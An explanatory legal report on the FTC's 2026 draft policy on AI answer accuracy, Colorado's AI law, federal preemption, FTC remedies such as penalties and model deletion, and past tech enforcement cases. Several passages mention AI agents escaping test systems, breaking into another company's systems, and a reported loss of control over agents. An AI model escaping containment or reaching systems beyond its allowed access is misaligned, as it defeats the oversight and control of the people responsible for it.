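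A company can avoid the problem by telling users about its aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the disclosure must make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those users requested or would expect. The usual limits on disclaimers apply, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

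Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and handle others carefully, but PPC Land points out that the FTC's draft doesn't define where this ends and ideological steering begins. Most users would probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help make a poison, but they might disagree about whether it should add a warning to a joke about an ethnic group. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under the FTC's approach, training a chatbot not to discriminate against particular groups could itself violate Section 5.

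The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of its draft policy statement as of early December 2026. The two commissioners voted for the draft, and comments closed on 31 July. The Federal Register's record, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. The agency could change the draft, adopt it as it stands or take no further action.

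### What Colorado's law now requires

Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that might push companies into deception. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes the main differences:

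| | 2024 law (repealed) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | A new duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" | The state's existing discrimination laws apply |
| **Companies that use AI for important decisions** | Impact assessments and a risk management policy | Notice before a decision and, after a bad outcome, a right to correct data and ask for human review |
| **Developers** | Had to document foreseeable risks of discrimination | Must explain intended uses, limitations and categories of training data |

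The new law covers technology that uses personal data and materially influences decisions in seven areas, such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. An employer that uses AI to rank applicants would have to comply. The law normally wouldn't cover a chatbot's answer to a student's question about the causes of the Civil War, so the FTC's example of distorted historical facts has little to do with what Colorado regulates.

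The FTC acknowledges the changes but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Its main objection is that an AI company can still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and might quietly alter the product's output to protect itself. Penalties of up to $20,000 per violation do create that pressure, but the law limits it. A developer isn't liable if the customer used the product in a way the developer didn't intend, and each company is responsible only for its share of the fault. A company also normally gets 60 days to fix a problem before the state attorney general can act.

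The attorney general took comments until 26 October on the rules that will fill in the law's details, according to Forkast (2026). Elon Musk's xAI challenged the old law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. A judge suspended enforcement that month because a replacement was likely, not because the law was invalid, according to Arnold & Porter. PPC Land reports that the order also covers amended versions of the law until the state finishes its rules and the court decides the challenge. This might delay enforcement of SB 26-189, but Arnold & Porter still advises companies to expect its requirements to apply from 1 January.

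### Can Section 5 override Colorado's law?

Federal law can displace state law if Congress expressly says so, if Congress takes over a whole field such as nuclear safety, or if the two laws conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* notes that Section 5 neither expressly displaces state law nor takes over a whole field. States have regulated deception alongside the FTC for decades, and every state has a law modelled on Section 5, according to Public Citizen's *Brief comment period for FTC’s AI policy statement ends soon*.

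The FTC therefore relies on a conflict between state and federal law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described a law such as Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The principle is sound. If a state ordered companies to lie to their customers, they couldn't obey both that order and Section 5, and the federal law would override the state's. But such a state law is hard to find, and Public Knowledge and its partners write that the agency hasn't identified one.

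Suppose a developer discovers its hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. It retrains the tool and tells employers what it changed and why. It has reduced its risk under Colorado's law and deceived nobody. If it had hidden the change and advertised that the tool's rankings were unaltered, the FTC could sue it for lying. The two laws still wouldn't conflict, because Colorado's law didn't require the developer to lie.

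The FTC's draft makes its preemption claim harder to defend because it says a company can avoid deception by disclosing its aims. If so, a company can usually comply with both the state law and the federal ban on deception. The FTC would have a much better case against a state that required altered answers and also prohibited companies from telling users about them.

The FTC could also argue that a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. A court can find a conflict on that ground even when a company could obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might say laws like Colorado's encourage companies to alter output in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. The FTC would need evidence that companies do this and that users can't understand the disclosures. It would also have to rely on the purpose of Section 5, which is to protect consumers and competition.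 The goal of a single, light national policy on AI comes from the President's order, and he can't preempt state law merely by announcing a policy.

A final policy statement wouldn't change much about this. The FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that "define with specificity" which practices are illegal. In a policy statement, the FTC explains how it reads the law and what cases it may bring, but the statement doesn't impose new duties on companies or cancel a state law. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges must also interpret statutes themselves and can't defer to an agency just because the wording is unclear.

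The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued its maker under Vermont law for inadequate warnings. The Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a regulation that federal law preempted such lawsuits. The Court gave that declaration no weight and held that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by strengthening its label. An AI company that can add a disclosure could obey both in much the same way.

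The FTC might never have to defend its theory directly. Colorado's attorney general could sue a developer, which could then raise preemption as a defence, or the Justice Department's task force could challenge the state. If the FTC sued a company for deception, a judge could decide only whether the company had misled its customers. Meanwhile, companies can't safely ignore state law. As PYMNTS's *Colorado Pares Back AI Law as FTC Raises New Questions* notes, the proposal doesn't change their existing obligations.

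Colorado's law could still fail on free-speech grounds. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that SB 26-189 violates developers' rights by forcing them to train models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold some answers. That objection would be strongest if the state used the law against a chatbot's opinions, and is much weaker against the requirements to notify job applicants and allow human review of decisions.

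### Does the FTC's proposal itself police speech?

The FTC would probably answer that it would be punishing a false claim about a product, not an opinion. Any company could build a conservative, socialist or Catholic chatbot as long as it was honest about the chatbot's viewpoint. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, points out in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now use AI for financial, legal and medical questions, so its integrity matters to them as consumers.

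Critics reply that the FTC can't apply this theory without judging what the chatbot says. To find that a company has distorted an answer, the agency must first decide what the undistorted answer would have been. Public Knowledge and its partners say no such baseline exists for a language model. A newly trained model only continues text, often strangely. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it becomes a useful assistant, so every version that reaches the public reflects their choices.

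The groups compare the proposal to a federal policy for newspapers. Most newspapers promise accuracy, and all of them choose which facts to emphasise. If an agency could call those choices deceptive and require a newspaper to display a prominent notice about its ideology, few people would see that as ordinary consumer protection.

The FTC rejected a similar idea in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Techdirt, Timothy Muris, then the chairman, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a task that the First Amendment leaves to the public.

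Even a rule that applied equally to every hidden bias would raise free-speech problems, and the FTC's examples are one-sided. The agency warns about developers who pursue "so-called 'equity'" or correct historical injustices, but gives no example of a developer who plays down racism or climate change. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that this is viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow. They add that a future commission could use the same theory against chatbots whose answers on vaccines it disliked.

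The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A company could state which data it used or publish its system prompt without adopting anyone's political opinion. A notice that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be different, because the company may sincerely believe its changes make the answers more accurate. The groups support factual disclosures and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants wanted some transparency about system prompts.

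The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, but the groups say its draft contains no survey or complaint data showing what consumers expect from a chatbot. The marketing quoted in the draft doesn't show that consumers all expect the same thing. Someone who chooses Grok for "unfiltered answers" may want something different from someone who chooses Claude because it sounds safe.

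The critics also call the draft a prior restraint, or suppression of speech in advance. They rely on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers' suppliers lists of objectionable books, and the police followed up. That comparison seems premature, because the FTC hasn't named a company as a target or listed answers it wants removed. But the agency quoted OpenAI's and Anthropic's marketing in the draft and has since demanded marketing materials from both. The companies might decide that changing their chatbots' answers is easier than testing the theory in court.

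The free-speech problem depends largely on what the FTC would have to prove. If a company advertised that it never adjusted its chatbot's political answers, but internally instructed staff to make those answers favour one party, the FTC could prove the claim false without deciding which party was right. If the company had promised only a "helpful" assistant, the FTC would have to argue from the answers themselves, and a court would be much more likely to see the case as an attempt to control speech.

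## What can the FTC make a company do or pay?

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, however serious the harm. It can order the company to stop and to change its practices, and it can sometimes get refunds for customers. It can seek civil penalties, currently up to $53,088 per violation, only if the company broke an earlier order, a rule or a specific law such as COPPA, or knowingly did something the FTC had already condemned in another case. In a few cases about misused data, the FTC has also made companies destroy AI models.

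### A first violation of Section 5

Many people assume that a company found guilty of deceiving consumers pays a fine. But if the FTC wins a first deception case before its own administrative judge, the result is an order to stop. If it wins in federal court, the result is an injunction. The FTC can't normally get civil penalties from a company just because its advertising was deceptive, according to the law firm post Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744?*

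Companies often agree to pay something in a first case anyway. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and accessiBe paid $1 million, both in settlements. A company may prefer paying a settlement to years of litigation, especially if the FTC could eventually ask a court for refunds.

### Three routes to a civil penalty

A company that violates a final FTC order owes a penalty for each violation, whether it lost a case or signed the order in a settlement. The government doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was violating the order. The Attorney General can sue for the money, and the judge can also issue new orders to the company. Facebook's $5 billion FTC penalty came from a case of this kind.

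If a company disobeys a federal court's injunction, the court can punish it for contempt. The judge decides how much the company must pay, and there is no fixed amount per violation.

A company that breaks a rule or a specific law, such as COPPA, the Take It Down Act or ROSCA, can face a penalty even for a first breach.

The FTC can seek penalties from a company that was never under an order if the company knowingly does something the agency has already ruled illegal in a case against someone else. To show that a company knew the conduct was illegal, the agency can send it a "Notice of Penalty Offenses", which lists the conduct and the earlier decisions. The FTC says receiving a notice doesn't mean it suspects the company of anything.

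The earlier decision has to come from a contested administrative case, because Congress excluded consent orders in 1994. The FTC's settlements with DoNotPay, Workado and other AI companies therefore can't support a penalty of this kind against OpenAI or Anthropic. The agency could rely on older decisions about unsupported advertising claims, such as its 1972 Firestone ruling on tyres, but a judge might doubt that a chatbot maker knew from that ruling that its own conduct was illegal. The company can also dispute the facts afresh and ask the judge to review the FTC's earlier legal conclusion.

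### What 10,000 violations could cost

The statute still lists a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 per violation, but inflation adjustments had raised it to $53,088 by January 2025 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The amount would normally have risen again in January 2026, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. In April 2026, the White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

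Suppose a chatbot company promises to delete conversations after 30 days. It keeps those of 10,000 users and trains a model on them. If each user counts as one violation, the maximum penalty depends on who the users are and on the company's history:

| Situation | Calculation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The users are adults, and this is the company's first Section 5 case. | No penalty available | $0 |
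| The users are under 13, and the company broke COPPA by collecting their conversations without parental consent. | 10,000 × $53,088 | $530.88 million |
| The users are adults, but an order from an earlier case forbids the company to mislead people about how long it keeps their data. | 10,000 × $53,088 | $530.88 million |

If the users were 15, the company would owe no civil penalty in a first case, just as if they were adults.

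The total also depends on how the judge counts offences. The law treats each day of a continuing failure to obey an order as a separate offence. If the judge considered the failure to delete the conversations to be one breach lasting 200 days, the maximum would be about $10.6 million, a fiftieth of the figure in the table. The company would argue for this daily count, and the government for counting users or conversations.

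Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives $53,088 as the most the agency can seek in litigation. When a company breaks a rule, the court must consider how much the company was to blame, whether it had done similar things before, whether it can pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business. The court can also consider anything else that "justice may require".

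The amount of a settlement also reflects each side's risk of losing in court. The company might dispute how many children were involved or deny knowing their ages. The government might accept less money in return for quick payment and stricter rules. TikTok's $400 million COPPA settlement, for example, equals the current maximum penalty for only about 7,500 violations, although the government alleged that millions of children had used the app. A large AI company could therefore face a theoretical maximum of billions of dollars and settle for a small fraction of it.

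### Why refunds became harder to get

Until 2021, the FTC could often get money for consumers by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b). This was its main way to get money for first violations of the FTC Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

The Supreme Court ended the practice in a case about Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans online. The loan terms suggested that customers could repay in one instalment, but the fine print let the companies keep renewing the loans and charging more. A trial judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award.

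Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) gives the justices' two main reasons. First, Section 13(b) refers to a "permanent injunction", which stops future conduct and doesn't repay people for past losses. Second, two years after passing Section 13(b), Congress passed Section 19, which allows refunds only under certain conditions. Congress would have had little reason to do so if the FTC could already get the same money without conditions.

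The FTC can still use Section 19, but for an ordinary Section 5 violation it has to bring two cases:

1. The agency wins an administrative case against the company and waits until the order is final, which may take years if the company appeals.
2. It then sues in court and shows that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

The FTC must start the administrative case within three years of the conduct, and the court case within a year of that case's order becoming final. Under the U.S. Code, the judge can then order refunds, cancel contracts or award damages, but not punitive damages.

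The need to show dishonesty could greatly affect whether AI companies have to refund customers. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for six months, or $1.2 million in total, for a chatbot advertised as having a safety filter that its maker wrongly believes works. The FTC can prove deception without showing that the company knew its claim was false, but it probably can't recover the money through Section 19 if the mistake was honest. It would have a much better case for refunds if managers had seen test results showing that the filter failed and kept advertising it.

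Under Section 19, a judge can compensate "other persons, partnerships, and corporations" as well as customers. In principle, this could include a business such as Hugging Face after an AI agent broke into its systems. But the FTC would have to show that the AI company's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, and an accident in a test usually isn't.

If a company breaks an FTC rule or the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the agency can ask a court for refunds without first winning an administrative case. A chatbot company that hid its renewal terms could therefore have to repay subscribers sooner than one that exaggerated its chatbot's safety.

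Some members of Congress want to reverse the Supreme Court's decision. In April 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to restore refunds under Section 13(b), her third attempt since the ruling, according to *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority* (MLex, 2026). House Democrats followed on 30 July with a bill that *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) describes as a way to return money to victims of fraud. The House passed a similar bill in 2021, but the Senate didn't. Neither 2026 bill appears to have become law as of early December.

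### Can the FTC get an injunction after the conduct has stopped?

The FTC can still use Section 13(b) to stop harmful conduct, sometimes very quickly. In a debt relief case listed in the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026), the agency filed its complaint on 14 July 2025, and the court issued a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing from the defendants. It issued a preliminary injunction on 8 August. The FTC could seek a similarly fast order if a chatbot were encouraging children to hurt themselves and its maker refused to act.

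The FTC's powers are less clear once a company has stopped the conduct in question. Section 13(b) lets the FTC sue when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2017 the FTC sued the drug maker Shire ViroPharma over a long series of filings that had allegedly delayed cheaper versions of an antibiotic. The filings had ended about five years earlier. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2019, refusing to "stretch Section 13(b) beyond its clear text", according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019).

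In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, applied the limit at a later stage, in the FTC's monopoly case against Meta. He held that the agency could "enjoin only conduct that currently violates the law or imminently will", as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) quotes him. The FTC therefore couldn't win just by showing that Meta might have had a monopoly in the past.

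The FTC has appealed. It argues that no other court has required it to prove a violation at the time of the decision, which comes after years of preparation and a trial (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). The agency also worries that companies could escape an injunction by dragging out a case.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Meta, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a judge can prevent delay with a temporary injunction. It adds that the FTC told Congress in 2021 that courts were refusing injunctions over conduct that had ended. The agency asked Congress to add "has violated" to Section 13(b), a change that the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026) would make. That request weakens the FTC's argument that the law already covers such cases, but it doesn't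 settle what a judge should do when a violation ends during a lawsuit. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the more relevant court is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In 1985 it decided that an injunction requires a wrong that is continuing or likely to recur. If an AI company's agent escaped from a test in July and the company disconnected its test systems in August, the company would argue that there was nothing left to stop. The FTC would look for signs that it could happen again, such as earlier escapes or a safeguard that staff could easily switch off. California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times, if true, would help the FTC show that risk.

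Even if the company won that argument, the FTC could still bring an administrative case over past conduct, because it can bring one against a company that "has been or is" breaking the law. This would be slower than going to federal court, but the agency could still get an order governing the company's future tests.

### What an order can require

An order can go further than telling a company to stop lying. The FTC may add requirements that make another violation less likely, as long as they have a reasonable relation to what the company did wrong. In privacy and data security cases, companies have typically had to:

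- run a written programme to identify and reduce risks, with a named employee in charge
- hire an independent assessor, who usually reports every two years
- have a senior manager certify each year that the company is complying
- keep records and answer the FTC's questions about compliance.

An administrative order normally lasts 20 years, so it will probably outlast the company's current models. The 20 years can start again if the government sues over a violation. The company and the FTC may also disagree about who can change the terms. In Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer argues that a federal court, not the FTC, controls the company's 2020 privacy settlement.

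The FTC can also ban a product or practice, usually for a limited time, as it did when it barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A similar order might stop a company from offering a companion chatbot to teenagers until an assessor confirmed that its safeguards worked.

For an AI company whose agents had escaped a test system, a more likely order would require the company to check each test system's internet connection, log what agents do, and report break-ins to the FTC within a set number of days. An outside assessor could examine the logs. The order would not guarantee that agents stayed inside the test system, but it would make a careless repeat expensive, since each violation could bring a penalty.

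### LabMD and vague orders

An order has to be clear enough for the company to know what would violate it. LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, lost a case before the FTC's commissioners in 2016. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a document with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The commissioners ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

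In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but found that the order didn't tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the agency's expert would say that a reasonable security programme needed a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert would say that it didn't. The order gave the judge hearing the contempt case no way to choose between them, so that judge would end up designing the programme.

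An order to "make Claude reasonably safe" would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, since experts disagree more about AI safety than about passwords. An order not to run hacking tests on a system connected to the internet would be much easier to enforce. After the LabMD decision, the FTC wrote more detailed data security orders. Other appeals courts don't have to follow LabMD, and companies that settle give up their right to challenge an order. But a vague term can still make it harder for the government to prove that a company violated the order.

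However, a detailed rule written for today's test systems may become useless over 20 years or get in the way of a better safeguard. The FTC can revise an order when facts change, but someone has to notice the problem and ask for a revision.

### Model deletion

Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy algorithms or models they built from wrongly obtained data. A company that deleted only the data could still keep much of what it had gained from it.

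In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete data collected through a Facebook personality quiz and any algorithms derived from it. The firm had used the data to build profiles of voters. Users were told that the quiz wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information, but it did, and it also collected data about their friends. The firm had already gone bankrupt and didn't contest the case, so the order mattered more as a precedent than for its practical effect.

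**Everalbum (2021).** Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition technology, misled many of them about whether the app's facial recognition feature was switched on, and kept photographs after people closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete former users' photographs and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' images. It paid no penalty, so losing the models was probably the most expensive part of the settlement.

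**WW and Kurbo (2022).** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company violated COPPA by collecting their data without proper parental consent. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

None of these companies fought the remedy in court, so the cases don't show whether a judge would order it over a company's objections. The cases also involved fairly narrow products. Destroying a facial recognition model is very different from destroying the model behind ChatGPT, which people use for thousands of unrelated purposes.

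### Could the FTC make OpenAI delete a large model?

If a company took no data wrongly, the three cases give the FTC little support for ordering it to delete its model. Suppose a company falsely advertises that it tests every model in isolation. The claim may have helped sell the model, but it didn't help build it. The FTC could order the company to correct the claim and improve its tests, but deletion would be hard to justify as a reasonable response.

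The company might also rely on the Supreme Court's decision about Tucker's loans. If the FTC asked a federal judge to take away a model because of the company's past conduct, this could look like taking away past profits, which Section 13(b) doesn't allow. The FTC would have a better argument in an administrative case, or if continued use of the model was itself harming people. Even then, restricting the dangerous use would usually be easier to defend than destroying the model. For example, the FTC could bar a model from running hacking tests without supervision but let people keep using it to write letters.

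The case is harder when only a small part of a model's training data was wrongly obtained. For example, a company might train a general model on public text and then on 10,000 children's conversations collected in breach of COPPA. If it kept a copy from before the second stage, it could destroy the later version and go back to the earlier one, which would be a real but manageable loss.

If the company had mixed the conversations into the original training text, it might have to retrain the model from scratch. Everalbum's order covered models built even partly from the images in question, so the FTC could ask for the same here. The company would reply that the conversations were a tiny part of the training data and that millions of innocent users would lose the product. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular data without retraining, but proving that nothing remains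 is difficult. A judge might therefore prefer a compromise, such as deleting the conversations, blocking the model from repeating them and leaving them out of the next version.

Deletion would achieve even less if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. The FTC could make the company destroy its own copies, but it would have no practical way to recover every copy others had downloaded.

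## What have FTC investigations of technology firms led to?

FTC investigations of technology firms that led to public action have usually ended in a settlement. Companies accused for the first time have mostly accepted an order and paid no fine, unless the FTC accused them of breaking a specific law such as COPPA. The biggest payments came from Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier order, and Amazon, which agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscriptions. Other investigations ended with no action. It is less clear whether FTC orders change how companies behave, since Google, Facebook and Twitter all faced a second case after signing one.

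### Nine cases compared

The table covers nine well-known cases. All except Street View ended in settlements, so the conduct listed for them is what the FTC alleged. The FTC often doesn't say when an investigation began, so some of the durations start from a public complaint or an earlier order.

| Case | Conduct | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google Street View, 2010** | Camera cars collected data from people's wireless networks. | Closed without action | 5 months from Google's disclosure |
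| **Microsoft Passport, 2002** | Microsoft overstated the security of its sign-in service. | Order, no fine | About 1 year from a complaint by privacy groups |
| **Google Buzz, 2011** | Google used Gmail data to start a social network. | Order, no fine | 13 months from the launch of Buzz |
| **Snapchat, 2014** | Messages that were supposed to disappear could be saved. | Order, no fine | About 1 year from a complaint by a privacy group |
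| **Google and Safari, 2012** | Google tracked people who had been told it wouldn't. | $22.5 million for breaking the Buzz order | 10 months from the final order |
| **Facebook, 2019** | Facebook misled users about who could get their data. | $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order | Almost 7 years from the final order |
| **Twitter, 2022** | Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising. | $150 million for breaking a 2011 order | 11 years from the first order |
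| **Amazon Alexa, 2023** | Amazon kept children's voice recordings too long. | $25 million under COPPA | 4 years from a complaint by advocacy groups |
| **Amazon Prime, 2025** | Amazon enrolled people without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. | $2.5 billion under ROSCA | About 4½ years from the start of the investigation |

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't under any known FTC order, so the Microsoft, Buzz and Snapchat cases are better guides to what a first deception case might cost them than Facebook's $5 billion penalty. Google, Meta and Snap also make chatbots, but they are still under orders that forbid them to mislead people about privacy. If one of them misled users about what happens to their chats, it could owe a penalty straight away.

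### Street View and the closures nobody sees

Google's Street View cars took photographs for its maps. From 2007 they also carried software that recorded the location of wireless networks, to improve Google's location services. According to the FTC's closing letter (2010), a request from Hamburg's data protection authority in 2010 led Google to discover that the software had also been collecting "payload" data. Payload data is the content people send over a network, such as emails. Claburn (2010), in *FTC Ends Google Street View Investigation*, reports that Google blamed experimental code written by one of its engineers.

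Google disclosed its Street View data collection in May 2010, and the FTC closed its inquiry on 27 October. JURIST's *FTC ends Google privacy inquiry* (2010) reports that David Vladeck, who ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection, criticised Google for not noticing the collection until a regulator asked, and said its internal review had broken down. But Google had pledged to strengthen its privacy controls and not to use the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC halts investigation of Google's Street View* (2010), and Vladeck accepted these assurances.

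EPIC, which had urged the FTC to investigate, objected that the agency closed the case without dealing with the illegal collection, while other countries penalised Google for it. Later findings support the criticism. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission reported that the engineer had told colleagues what his code would collect, so others at Google could have known about the collection. In 2013 more than 35 states settled with the company for $7 million.

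The Street View case resembles the 2026 safety incidents more than most FTC cases do. Google found that its system had accessed data it shouldn't have, called this a mistake and promised to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic could hope for the same result, though the FTC now has a reason to check such an explanation against internal documents before accepting it.

Outsiders know about Street View because the closing letter became public. The FTC releases some of these letters, but it doesn't seem to publish a regular count of the consumer-protection investigations it closes, so there is no reliable figure for how many end in action. A list built from FTC press releases will make action look more common than it is. If staff opened 50 investigations, settled 15 and closed 35, the public might see only the 15 that settled. The FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, which has had no announced outcome, would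 be missing from such a list if nobody had leaked the FTC's demand for information.

### First orders without a fine

Microsoft Passport let people use one password on many websites, and a related service stored their card details. In August 2002 the FTC alleged that Microsoft had exaggerated the service's security, collected more information than it admitted, and misdescribed parents' control over children's accounts. The agency didn't allege that anyone had broken in. Under a 20-year order, Microsoft agreed to run a security programme and have an outside expert check it every two years.

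The FTC could use the same approach against an AI company that exaggerated how well it isolated its test systems, even if no agent had escaped.

Google launched Buzz, a social network, inside Gmail in February 2010. Buzz suggested connections based on the people users emailed most, and could reveal those contacts to others. The FTC alleged that Google had promised to use Gmail data only to provide email, and that it enrolled some people in parts of Buzz even after they declined to join. The 2011 settlement was the first in which the FTC required a company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme. An outside assessor has to review the programme every two years until 2031.

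**Snapchat.** The app appealed to users because messages vanished after a few seconds, but according to the FTC, recipients could easily save them, for example by opening them in another app. The agency also alleged that Snapchat collected contacts from users' address books without permission, and that its poor security allowed attackers to compile 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. In a 2014 settlement, Snapchat accepted 20 years of privacy monitoring. A later check of its compliance with that settlement led FTC staff to investigate its My AI chatbot.

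Most of these allegations concerned specific promises that the FTC could compare with how the product worked.

### Google and Twitter pay for breaking their orders

The FTC alleged that Google broke its Buzz order within months. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep them from being tracked by its advertising cookies, small files that identify a browser. According to the FTC, Google then got around those settings. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the deal because it let Google deny wrongdoing.

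The FTC's first order against Twitter followed two break-ins in 2009, when hackers gained administrative control of the service. The order took effect in 2011 and barred the company from misleading users about security and privacy. In 2019 Twitter admitted that it had targeted advertising at people using phone numbers and email addresses they had supplied to protect their accounts. The FTC concluded that this violated the order, according to a July 2026 letter to the agency published by Senator Markey's office. The practice had begun in 2013 and affected more than 140 million people.

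Twitter settled in May 2022 for $150 million (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FTC Looks For Input On X Petition To Set Aside Privacy Order*). A new order added security duties for another 20 years. The commissioners approved the settlement unanimously, and the two Republicans called it "excellent".

A chatbot company could do something similar by asking users for their dates of birth to protect children, then using them to choose advertisements. If the company were under an FTC order that prohibited this, it could face a large civil penalty.

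### Facebook, from the 2012 order to 2026

Facebook has been in dispute with the FTC over privacy for most of the past 15 years. In November 2011 the agency accused it of deceiving users in several ways, including by making public some information they had marked as private. Facebook accepted an order that became final in August 2012. It paid nothing, but had to stop misrepresenting how private users' information was and maintain a reasonable programme to protect their privacy.

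The alleged violations concerned Facebook apps that could collect information about the friends of people who installed them. Facebook had explained this on its main privacy settings page in May 2012. According to the FTC, it removed the explanation four months after the order became final but kept sharing the data. Even people who chose the strictest settings had their data shared unless they found a separate page for apps and opted out there.

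In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop developers from collecting data about users' friends. It separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing lasted until at least June 2018. Facebook usually didn't screen developers before giving them access. It relied on punishing those who broke its rules, but the FTC alleged that Facebook's enforcement decisions often depended on whether the developer made Facebook money.

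One of these apps was a personality quiz whose data reached the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. It obtained data from about 87 million profiles, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The scandal broke in March 2018, and the FTC investigated for about a year before announcing the settlement in July 2019.

**The settlement.** Besides paying $5 billion, Facebook had to reorganise how it made decisions about privacy. The main terms were:

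- an independent privacy committee on the board of directors
- compliance officers whom only that committee could remove
- quarterly certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false one
- a written privacy review before each new or changed product
- a report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone had compromised the data of 500 or more users.

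The duty to report incidents would be easy to adapt to an AI company, with a threshold based on what an agent had accessed.

Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. MPR News (2019) noted that some experts had expected the FTC to fine Zuckerberg personally or seriously limit his authority.

The commissioners approved the deal with Facebook by three votes to two. In dissent, Rohit Chopra objected that it did not change the business model behind the violations, because Facebook could still profit from collecting as much data as possible for advertising. He also criticised the broad protection the deal gave executives from claims over past conduct. Rebecca Slaughter, who also dissented, doubted that the money and new procedures would deter Facebook, and would have preferred to take the company and Zuckerberg to court.

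The majority replied that the agency was unlikely to win as much in court, and that a lawsuit would have delayed any improvement for years. This was a serious argument, since no earlier FTC privacy penalty came close to $5 billion. But because of the settlement, Facebook's executives never had to answer the allegations at trial.

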